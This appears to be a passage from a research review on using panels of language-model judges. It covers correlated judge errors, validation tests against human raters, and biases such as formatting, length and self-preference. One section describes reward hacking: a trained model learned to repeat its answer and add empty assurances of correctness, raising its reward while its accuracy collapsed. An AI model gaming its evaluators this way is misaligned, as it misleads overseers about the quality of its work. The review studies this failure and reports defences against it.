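Developers often treat disagreement among judges as a sign that an answer needs checking, but this misses mistakes that every judge makes. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often judges share mistakes about factual claims. They took true statements from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and changed a number or a name in each to make it false. Three small judges, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, accepted or rejected the claims from memory.

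The main analysis used only changes that GPT-4o could detect, to exclude claims that were too obscure. All three judges accepted 34 of 214 claims with a false number, 3.13 times as many as independent errors would produce. All three accepted 9 of 286 claims with a false name, 18.13 times the number expected from independent errors, but this ratio is large mainly because the expected number is only about 0.5.

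Of all the claims with changed numbers, including those that GPT-4o missed, the judges unanimously accepted about 20%. Checking only the claims on which the judges disagreed would have missed all of these. On 190 false scientific claims from another dataset, SciFact, the three small judges unanimously accepted 10, while a panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, unanimously accepted 21.

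Giving the judges new information worked much better than requiring more agreement among them. When Zhou and Lin gave the three small judges a trusted reference text for each claim, unanimous false acceptances fell to zero on both kinds of FEVER claims and on SciFact, though the judges' errors on SciFact remained somewhat correlated. With references found by a basic keyword search, the majority accepted fewer false claims on SciFact (1.6%, down from 21.1%) but also fewer true ones (29.5%, down from 59.5%). Questions of taste have no reference text, so the closest equivalent for preferences would be ratings from people.

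Average correlations can also understate how often every judge on a panel fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations don't determine this rate. For example, all the judges on panel X fail together on one answer in four, while those on panel Y never do. Chen also tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. These models were solving problems, not judging answers, and 17 failures is a small number, but the result is a reason not to infer the risk of a unanimous mistake from the effective number of votes.

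### Whether a panel is harder to game

So far, the answers have been fixed before the judges see them. A model trained to score well can learn to produce answers that the judges overrate, so its scores rise while its answers stop improving or get worse. This is called reward hacking.

A panel should be harder to fool than a single judge, because a phrase that fools only one of nine judges adds little to the average score. But if a phrase fools all nine, training will favor it as strongly as it would with one judge.

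According to Afrin and Shihab, a 2023 study by Thomas Coste and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, and another that year by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did not eliminate it. In the second study, reward models that already differed before preference training worked better as a group than ones that differed only in that training. But all the models in a group still shared some faults, which the model they were used to train could exploit.

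Later theory fits these findings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against the average of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result as n grows. The gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of reward models would roughly halve it. The guarantee does not hold for reward models that share the same flawed preferences.

Afrin and Shihab analyze a simpler form of pressure, in which a developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner tends to be an answer that the judges overrate. If the errors of the average score are normally distributed with variance v, the winner's expected score exceeds its true quality by at most

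√(2v × ln K),

apart from any error that affects all answers to the prompt equally. For one judge with an error variance of 1 and 32 answers, the limit is 2.63. For nine judges with Kohli's correlation, v is 1/2.18 and the limit is 1.78. For nine independent judges it would be 0.88. The limit keeps rising with K, so the correlated panel reaches 2.63 at about 1,900 answers. A panel buys room for a longer search, but not immunity.

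In one experiment, a very small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and a panel of five judges scored them. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using one of the five judges did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The panel also overrated its chosen solutions less. Using only the judge that performed best on separate data gave a correct solution for 7.5% of the problems, but the difference from the panel was inconclusive. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average, including CARE, which tries to remove biases that the judges share.

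Using a stronger judge is another defense. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a single judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that three frontier models all marked as unmet. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

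The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required point. A panel that combined them would probably make similar mistakes. The criteria also had gaps. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, frontier models that used the criteria preferred its answers, while frontier models asked for an overall judgment preferred the original model's. Adding judges that all use the same criteria would not fill such a gap.

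*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a model, Qwen3-4B-Base, directly against a panel. The model solved school mathematics problems, and its reward depended on the probability a judge gave to "Yes" as the reply to "Is the answer correct?" When the model was its own judge, accuracy first rose above 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty assurances, such as that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct.

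The researchers then used four judges from different families: the model itself, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. The reward was the average of their log probabilities, so a single judge that put nearly all its probability on "No" could lower it sharply. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the judges approved. The judges were small and one was the model being trained, so a panel of stronger, separate models might have delayed the collapse.

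Giving a single judge a few correct answers helped more than adding three judges. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to one judge and showed it the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. The equivalent for preferences would be to mix some human ratings into the training, which their experiments did not test.

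## How a panel is tested against human ratings

An aggregator gives each answer one score, so researchers can test a panel as they would a single judge, by comparing its scores with human ratings. Sprejer and colleagues could not do this because they had no human ratings. People also disagree with one another, so a panel's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree among themselves. A judge that matches people 70% of the time is doing well if a typical person matches the others 65% of the time, but badly if that figure is 85%.

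### Why one agreement figure settles little

Researchers usually combine several people's ratings into a mean, median or majority vote and measure how closely the judge matches the result. A combined rating is easier to match than one person's, so a judge can agree with it more closely than people agree with one another and still be a worse rater than a typical person.

Suppose people's average opinion varies across answers with variance 1, and each person's rating adds independent noise with variance 1. One person's ratings then correlate with the average opinion at 1/√2, or 0.71, so a judge that correlates with it at 0.60 is a worse rater than that person. The mean of five people's ratings has a noise variance of 0.2, so the judge correlates with that mean at 0.60/√1.2 = 0.55. Two people's ratings correlate with each other at 0.50, and comparing 0.55 with 0.50 makes the judge look better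 than a person. A fair comparison also measures a sixth person against the mean of the five, which gives a correlation of 1/√(2 × 1.2) = 0.65. This is a matched human baseline, which measures how well one held-out person agrees with the combined ratings of the others.

High agreement can also hide a failure on rare cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find faulty sentence pairs in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of such pairs. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, while a panel of five people agreed with it on 93.4%. But only about one pair in 20 was faulty, so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed about 95% of the time. The models found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, whereas one person found 47%.

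Correcting for chance would expose such a judge, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report in *Reliability without Validity* that developers usually validate judges by exact agreement, without this correction. Norman et al. tested 21 judges from nine providers and concluded that exact agreement systematically overstates how well judges distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Single answers and whole models

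A judge can rank models correctly while being almost useless for comparing individual answers. Suppose people compare models A and B on 1,000 prompts and prefer A's answer on 600 of them. A judge also picks A on 600 prompts, but chooses those prompts at random. It will agree with people on about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the prompts, the rate expected by chance, so its kappa is about 0. Yet it gives A the same 60% win rate as people. A judge that identified each model by its writing style and used a rough estimate of that model's quality could reproduce a whole leaderboard.

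A judge can agree with people on most prompts and still rank the models wrongly if its errors all favor one model. Suppose people prefer A on 520 of the 1,000 prompts. If the judge picks B on 100 of those 520 and agrees with people on every other prompt, its agreement rate is 90%, but it ranks B first, 580 to 420. A bias toward the judge's own model family could have this effect.

Errors that cancel out across many prompts do little harm to a leaderboard, but they do harm a system that picks the best of several answers to one prompt. If one model wrote all the answers, knowing how good that model is on average doesn't help the system choose between them.

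Rankings also need enough comparisons, and having too few may partly explain why the judges' rankings on DSArena differed so much from the human one. Sun and colleagues based both kinds of ranking on 500 comparisons, or about 83 per model. This gives each model's win rate a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so chance alone could reorder closely matched models.

### The alternative annotator test

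None of these figures says how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result, based on whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its members does. It has five steps:

1. At least three people and the judge rate the same items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and measures how closely that person and the judge each match the remaining people on every item. For labels, the measure is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the root-mean-square distance from their scores.
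3. Each item gets a value d, which is 1 if the person is closer to the others, −1 if the judge is closer, and 0 if they tie.
4. A t-test checks whether the average of d is clearly below a cost allowance, ε. The statistic is t = (d̄ − ε)/(s/√n), where d̄ is the average, s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of items. If t is far enough below zero, the judge wins against that person.
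5. The researcher repeats this for each person and counts the wins. Running several tests makes a false win more likely, so a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, sets stricter thresholds. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

In the invented example below, three experts and a judge rate 100 answers.

| Expert left out | Judge closer | Tied | Expert closer | d̄ | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
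|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 56 | 22 | 0.00 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| B | 20 | 55 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| C | 15 | 50 | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

With three tests, two wins count after the correction if the two smallest p-values are both below about 0.018. The judge therefore wins against A and B and passes with an allowance of 0.2, but wins against nobody and fails with an allowance of 0.1. Each expert was closer to the group at least as often as the judge was, so passing shows only that the judge isn't much worse than most of them.

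A judge is cheaper than a person, so the allowance lets a developer accept a slightly worse rater. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. When they varied the allowance for four models, nearly all the models passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and almost none passed on any dataset below 0.05. Because the allowance can decide the result, a developer should set it before seeing the results.

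The test needs at least 30 items per person for the t-test to be valid. With an allowance of 0.2, the best judges usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and in half of the cases with fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150 items.

Calderon and colleagues compare judges by their average advantage probability, which is the share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the group as the person left out, averaged over all the people. In the example it is (0.78 + 0.75 + 0.65)/3, or about 0.73. On the remaining 27% of items, on average, the person was strictly closer. Because ties count in the judge's favor, a figure well above 0.5 doesn't mean that the judge is better than people.

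### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that ranged from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. With a plain prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset passed. Judges did best at tasks where people mostly agreed, such as identifying the sentiment of a restaurant review.

No model passed on MT-Bench, the only one of the ten datasets in which people compared two AI conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of the items and had an advantage probability of 0.77, but it won against none of the three experts, even with an allowance of 0.2. This result is less favorable than the 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. However, only about two experts had rated each item, so excluding one usually left a single person as the standard. A failed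 test also doesn't prove that a judge is worse than people, because the data may be too noisy to show that the judge is good enough.

The advantage probability can mislead when most items get the same score. On SummEval's news summaries, the small model Mistral-7B had the highest advantage probability of the six models, 0.62, although its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.12. People gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the source, and Mistral-7B also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest testing each quality separately and giving rare scores more weight.

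On the same dataset, voting did little to correct a scale problem that the judges share. In repeated samples of 100 items and three people, GPT-4o-mini won against none of the people with a plain prompt. With four human-rated examples in the prompt, it won against 77% of them on average. A majority vote over several models and prompts won against only 2%. Across the five datasets in this part of the study, such ensembles did not generally improve on prompts with examples.

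*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to a system that writes persuasive arguments. Language models scored the arguments, so the findings about which arguments work depended on whether those scores resembled people's. The judge had an advantage probability of 0.841 and agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time. A held-out person's ratings were therefore strictly closer than the judge's to the other people's ratings on an average of 15.9% of items. Even if the judge had never been strictly closer, the average difference between the person's advantage probability and the judge's would have been 0.159, which is below the allowance of 0.2 for experts but above the 0.1 for crowdworkers. The 72.0% is harder to interpret without knowing how often one person agrees with the majority of the others.

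### Why judges seem better on disputed items

A judge may do well on clear cases and badly on disputed ones, or the reverse, and an overall figure hides the difference. He et al. examined this by reanalyzing three studies of judges that rate software. The data were 1,163 code summaries with three human ratings each, 400 commit messages (notes that explain a change to a program) with six ratings each, and 124 code snippets that nine students had rated for readability. They used the best-performing judge from each study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

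The protocol used by He and colleagues first groups commit messages by how closely six people's scores agree. Consensus is high if all six gave the same score, partial if their scores span one point, and low if they span two or more. Half of the messages had low consensus on how well they explained the reason for a change. Within each group, the researchers measured the judge's agreement with the median human rating. They compared this with a matched human baseline, calculated by measuring each person's agreement with the median of the others.

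The table shows Krippendorff's alpha over all items for five of the nine comparisons.

| What people rated | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest | Judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Adequacy of summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
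| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judges fell below the matched baseline in all nine comparisons, though the shortfall for readability was not statistically clear. In the last two rows of the table, the judge agreed with the median more closely than people agreed with one another, so it would have come out ahead in the usual comparison.

On disputed items, judges sometimes beat the matched baseline. For the adequacy of low-consensus summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.45 in Java and 0.41 in Python, while held-out people scored about zero. This does not necessarily mean that the model judges difficult cases better than people do.

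The way researchers select disputed items can produce this lead by itself. Suppose people would give a summary a 3 on average, but two raters happen to give it a 1 and a 5. Their four-point disagreement puts the summary in the disputed group. A newcomer who gives it a 3 is two points from each of them and matches their median. The newcomer seems to be a better rater, but has the advantage that their rating played no part in selecting the summary, and a judge always has this advantage too.

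He and colleagues tested this explanation by treating one of the three human raters as the judge and scoring that person on the summaries where the other two disagreed. This human judge beat the baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30. The model's apparent superiority is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than a person would.

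Because the commit messages had six raters, He and colleagues could add another control, using three raters to determine which messages were disputed and the other three to provide the ratings for the comparison. They repeated this for all 20 ways of dividing the raters. On disputed explanations of why a change was made, GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among people, a lead of about 0.24. That lead fell to 0.06 with the matched baseline and to 0.03 with the raters separated, and neither lead was statistically clear. GPT-4 kept a small, clear lead of 0.07 when compared with individual raters, but that comparison did not use separate raters for selection and scoring.

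Selecting items that raters agree on also inflates human agreement, which is then perfect by definition. When high-consensus commit messages were selected without the left-out person's ratings, human agreement fell from 1 to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4's agreement was still clearly below both figures.

### Newer judges and multi-agent methods

The original judges were old models, so He and colleagues ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They also tested CodeVisionary, in which several agents score an item separately and then negotiate a consensus, and SE-Jury, which applies several judging strategies to an item and combines the results. None of the five brought a consistent gain, as each agreed with the median human rating better than the best original judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons.

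The two multi-agent methods did better than the three frontier models on readability. CodeVisionary had an alpha of 0.52 and SE-Jury 0.46, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 for the frontier models and a matched human baseline of 0.40. But they did worse on how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, where CodeVisionary had an alpha of 0.37 and SE-Jury −0.04, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for the frontier models.

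Both methods ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, to limit the cost. Comparing them with that model alone is a fairer way to see what the extra judgments add. He and colleagues did this with a measure they call human-ceiling agreement, which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual people as they are to one another. For each item, let C be the average distance between two people's ratings, D the average distance between the judge's rating and people's, and R the same distance for a random scorer. The measure is

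Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C),

where the weight w is R − C, or zero if that is negative. If three people all give an item a 5 on a five-point scale, C is 0, and a scorer that picks every score equally often has an R of 2. A judge that gives the item a 4 has a D of 1 and so scores 0.5 on that item. If the three people give it 1, 3 and 5, they are further from one another than the random scorer is from them, and the item gets no weight.

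By this measure, CodeVisionary beat GPT-5.4-mini alone in six of the nine comparisons and SE-Jury beat it in four, although many of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Some losses were large. On the conciseness of Python summaries, SE-Jury scored −0.69 and the single model scored 0.12. These results count against the idea that several judgments are reliably better than one, but they are weaker evidence about panels of models from different developers, because both methods used a single model throughout.

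### When few people rate the same items

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to rate all the items, so it doesn't suit most human ratings. Crowdworkers often stop after a few items, and visitors to a voting site each contribute only a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the test for such data. This version needs several ratings per item, but they don't have to come from the same people.

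Their test draws three human ratings for each item and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and calculates alpha again. If the human alpha is H and the mixed alpha is M, the judge may increase disagreement by a tenth:

M > H − 0.1 × (1 − H).

The researchers repeat this on many random resamples of the items, and the judge passes if the condition holds in about 95% of them. On SummEval, for example, the human alpha was 0.60, so the mixed alpha had to stay above 0.56. The mixed alpha was 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so GPT-5.6 Terra failed.

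Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges that reasoned step by step passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. A majority vote over three prompts for the same model passed in 83, or 41%, which modestly supports combining judgments. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised the number to 95, but that choice used the test results themselves.

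The CIFAR-10H dataset has known correct labels for its images, so the researchers could check whether the test passes the right judges. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. About 100 items were usually enough for a good judge to pass.

Preferences are harder to test this way. On most datasets where people chose between generated outputs, the human alpha was below 0.2. The test permits a larger loss when people disagree more, and in simulations even a random judge began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Below that, replacing a person with a judge may change little, but mainly because the human raters agree so little with each other.

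Sometimes only a small share of items has ratings from more than one person. SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a September 2026 paper with the same title, reports how often this leads to errors. When two raters share only 5% of their items, developers make the wrong decision about whether to deploy a judge 25% of the time. When they pick the best of ten judges, they choose wrongly 65% of the time. That is too often to rely on the ratings, though random choice would be wrong 90% of the time.

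When two people rate few of the same answers, their rate of agreement can't be measured precisely. Suppose they both rate the same 50 answers out of 1,000, a 5% overlap, and agree on 70% of them. The 95% margin of error is 13 percentage points, so their true agreement could be anywhere from 57% to 83%. A judge that matches people 72% of the time might then match them more or less often than another person would. With a 25% overlap, or 250 answers, the margin falls to 6 points.

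SnipVote recommends an overlap of about 25%, unless the judge is close to the borderline. It adds that spreading the shared items across informative groups, instead of choosing them at random, can halve the number of good judges that developers reject. *Metric Match* (2026) uses synthetic labels to choose a representative subset of items for people to rate. This reduced the error in estimates of a judge's reliability by an average of 18.7% compared with random selection.

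Reducing the number of human ratings matters most where raters are scarce. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes an acute shortage of experts who can evaluate programs in old languages such as COBOL, and proposes a framework for validating judges with few human labels. A developer who could collect 600 ratings and followed the 25% guideline could have people rate 480 answers, with a second person rating 120 of them. The developer could then measure how often two people agree, but the alternative annotator test needs at least three people to rate the same answers, so 600 ratings would cover at most 200 answers.

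## Where judges and people disagree

Averaging a panel's judgments cancels a disagreement with people only if the judges err in opposite directions. Recent studies have found some disagreements where this happens, but in many of the largest disagreements, all the judges err in the same direction.

### Formatting, length and position

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in a surface feature. In the formatting test, each judge compared 50 plain-prose answers with versions that added markdown headings, bullet points and bold text. The judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie. Its bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose markdown. In the length test, each judge compared 50 answers with versions that were on average 2.8 times as long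 but added no facts. A positive score in this test means a preference for the longer answer.

| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Average of the five | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Averaging the verdicts helps with length, because Claude and GPT-4o offset part of the others' preference for longer answers. It helps much less with formatting, because all five judges favor markdown. A majority vote could strengthen that bias. If the judges never called ties and voted independently, Gemini 2.5 Pro would choose markdown 88% of the time, but the majority of the five would choose it 92% of the time, a bias of 0.85, which is higher than any single judge's.

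People also preferred markdown, but less strongly than most of the judges did. Two annotators, including Soumik, preferred it 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough because the annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' bias also varied by subject. Claude always chose markdown for maths and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing, so some of the bias may reflect a real advantage of headings and lists in technical answers.

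Soumik compared nine ways of running the judges, including an uncorrected baseline. The most successful asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, and ran each judge twice with the answers swapped. On 400 human votes from MT-Bench, it raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, the highest of any setup. But it left Claude's formatting bias slightly higher, at 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better against that bias, cutting it to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined setup also made all five judges favor longer answers, raising their average length bias from 0.18 to 0.33. A correction that improves each judge can therefore remove the differences that averaging relies on.

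*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance on auditing judges recommends running at least two different models on each output and comparing their scores. This can expose a length bias that only one model has, but it will miss a formatting bias that they all share, which is why methods such as VoirDire rewrite the answers instead.

Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 for any judge. However, the test gave each judge two identical answers, and a judge that detects the match can return a tie. Order mattered more on the real MT-Bench answers. When Soumik swapped the answers and recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed, GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%. Awuni and colleagues, who used older open models, found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when they swapped the answers.

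The direction of position bias varies. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed data in which Llama 3.1 70B chose the first text 92% of the time in one test and GPT-3.5 chose the second 89% of the time in another. A panel would cancel some of this bias, but running each judge in both orders is more reliable. Swapping the order can also lower accuracy, because it turns some correct verdicts into ties. On 200 comparisons from LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, it lowered the accuracy of all five of Soumik's judges by 1.5 to 11 percentage points.

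### Familiar text

Judges seem to prefer answers from their own model family largely because the text is more familiar to them. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned, on average, about twice the probability to each token of text from their own family as to each token from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured preference by 61%.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored the other model's, and three were nearly neutral. These opposite biases don't necessarily cancel on a panel. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own. If these two judged each other's answers against their own, both would lean toward LongCat's, whereas two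 judges that each favored their own answers would offset each other.

Some of the apparent self-preference also comes from how researchers measure it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave higher scores to their own selections, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for quality and each judge's strictness.

A general preference for text written by models is a bigger problem for panels than a judge's preference for its own text. Żatuchin's data come from a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model, for 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preference and the text's general appeal would predict. The 95%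 confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data show no clear self-preference.

All five models favored GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones far more than people did, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Any average of the five models would therefore be at least 41 points above the human figure. Adding more models with the same preference would not have closed this gap. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be different now.

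### Charts and statistics

DSArena provides the most useful recent evidence on differences of substance, because its users voted on analyses of their own data. Sun and colleagues compared 500 of these votes with the verdicts of three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. Each judge matched about two thirds of the votes. The table shows how often people and judges chose the report with more of a given feature. Tool calls are steps in which the model ran code or used another tool.

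| Report with | Chosen by people | Chosen by judges, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| A shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |

People chose the report with more words only 2.9 percentage points more often than the judges did, so they were not simply rewarding length. Sun and colleagues suggest that users want to find the main results quickly and that figures help them do so. The judges' explanations put more emphasis on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support.

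In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. The three judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these comparisons, while people chose it in 41%. One of the comparisons involved a survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for an event to happen. All three judges preferred GPT-5.6 Terra's report. Two of them pointed out that it properly handled cases where the event had not yet happened and didn't treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference. The user preferred Claude Opus 4.6's report, which had stronger charts.

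This evidence is limited because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, and nobody independently checked their opinion. Each judge also disagreed with people on about 167 of the 500 comparisons, so the 37 conflicts could explain less than a quarter of its disagreements.

The differences were large enough to change the ranking of the 12 models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's ranking was closest to the human one, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was furthest from it. Sun and colleagues did not test a combined vote. It would probably have helped little in the conflicts between charts and correctness, where all three judges leaned the same way.

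Learned weights might help more, because people and judges can agree about an answer's qualities but value them differently. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 models and seven people compared two answers. All the models and people that saw a difference found answer A warmer and answer B more direct. The models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. One changed vote would have reversed the human result, so the example only illustrates the idea. If people consistently value directness more than the models do, learned weights could give it more influence.

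### Grammar and languages other than English

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to check two grammar benchmarks for language models, one in English and one in Quebec French. Both consist of minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of them meant to be acceptable. The data were 348 English pairs with about 20 human judgments each, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 each. The models either chose the better sentence or rated each sentence separately, and a panel took the majority of their choices. The models missed most of the faulty pairs in the English benchmark.

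Each validator had to find the pairs where at most half of the people chose the intended sentence. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of these pairs that a validator flagged with the share of its flags that were right. A perfect score is 1.

| Validator | English | Quebec French |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Majority of three people | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Best single model | 0.25 | 0.36 |
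| Panel of three models | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Three people did better than every model and the panel in both languages. The English result is uncertain because people rejected the intended sentence in only 19 pairs. The 95% confidence interval for the best model's difference from three people runs from −0.30 to 0.15. The panel was not meaningfully better than its best member in French and was clearly worse in English.

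The models also tended to flag good pairs that other models find hard. Gemini's ratings were the main filter, and ten open language models did 18.9 points worse on pairs that people supported but Gemini flagged than on pairs that both accepted. In Dutch, the gap was 13.4 points. Taking a majority vote of the three models did not remove the pattern, and the panel's gap in English and French was 32.1 points. Deleting the pairs Gemini flagged would raise the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random, making them look better than they are.

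The sentences in one Quebec French pair are identical except that one uses "copinages" and the other uses the English loanword "plugs". Among the native speakers, 92% chose "copinages", as intended, but six of the seven validators (three models with two methods each, plus the panel) flagged the pair. A panel of general-purpose models may include none with knowledge of the local usage.

Other studies also suggest that language matters, though the gap can be small. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with trained annotators on 3,864 items from medical rubrics. Agreement was high in both languages but 0.8 to 2.4 points lower in Chinese across all four categories. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a more direct bias. When a judge compared an English answer with a Chinese one, it favored the English answer, even after the researchers accounted for how predictable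 each text was to the judge. Averaging several judges would not remove this bias if the others had also learned mostly from English.

### Medicine, law and safety

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. The figure can depend heavily on the definition of agreement. In one of the studies, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority only 51% of the time.

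In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool. The three general-purpose models also served as judges. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over five criteria, such as accuracy, tau between each judge's ranking and the physicians' was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5.

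Combining the judges gave a tau of −0.07, well below their average of 0.18. These figures are coarse because four systems give only six pairs to order. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, which the physicians ranked last. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and the physicians ranked its tool first. Only about 1% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey. Neither OpenEvidence's role nor the low response rate explains why the panel did worse than its average member.

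Judges can also differ in how strict they are. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians gave answers on one set of diagnostic cases a mean score of 74%. Gemini also gave them 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. Averaging the three judges gives 63%, which is 11 points too low, because no judge scored too high to offset the two that scored too low. A few human ratings would be enough to correct the judges' scale.

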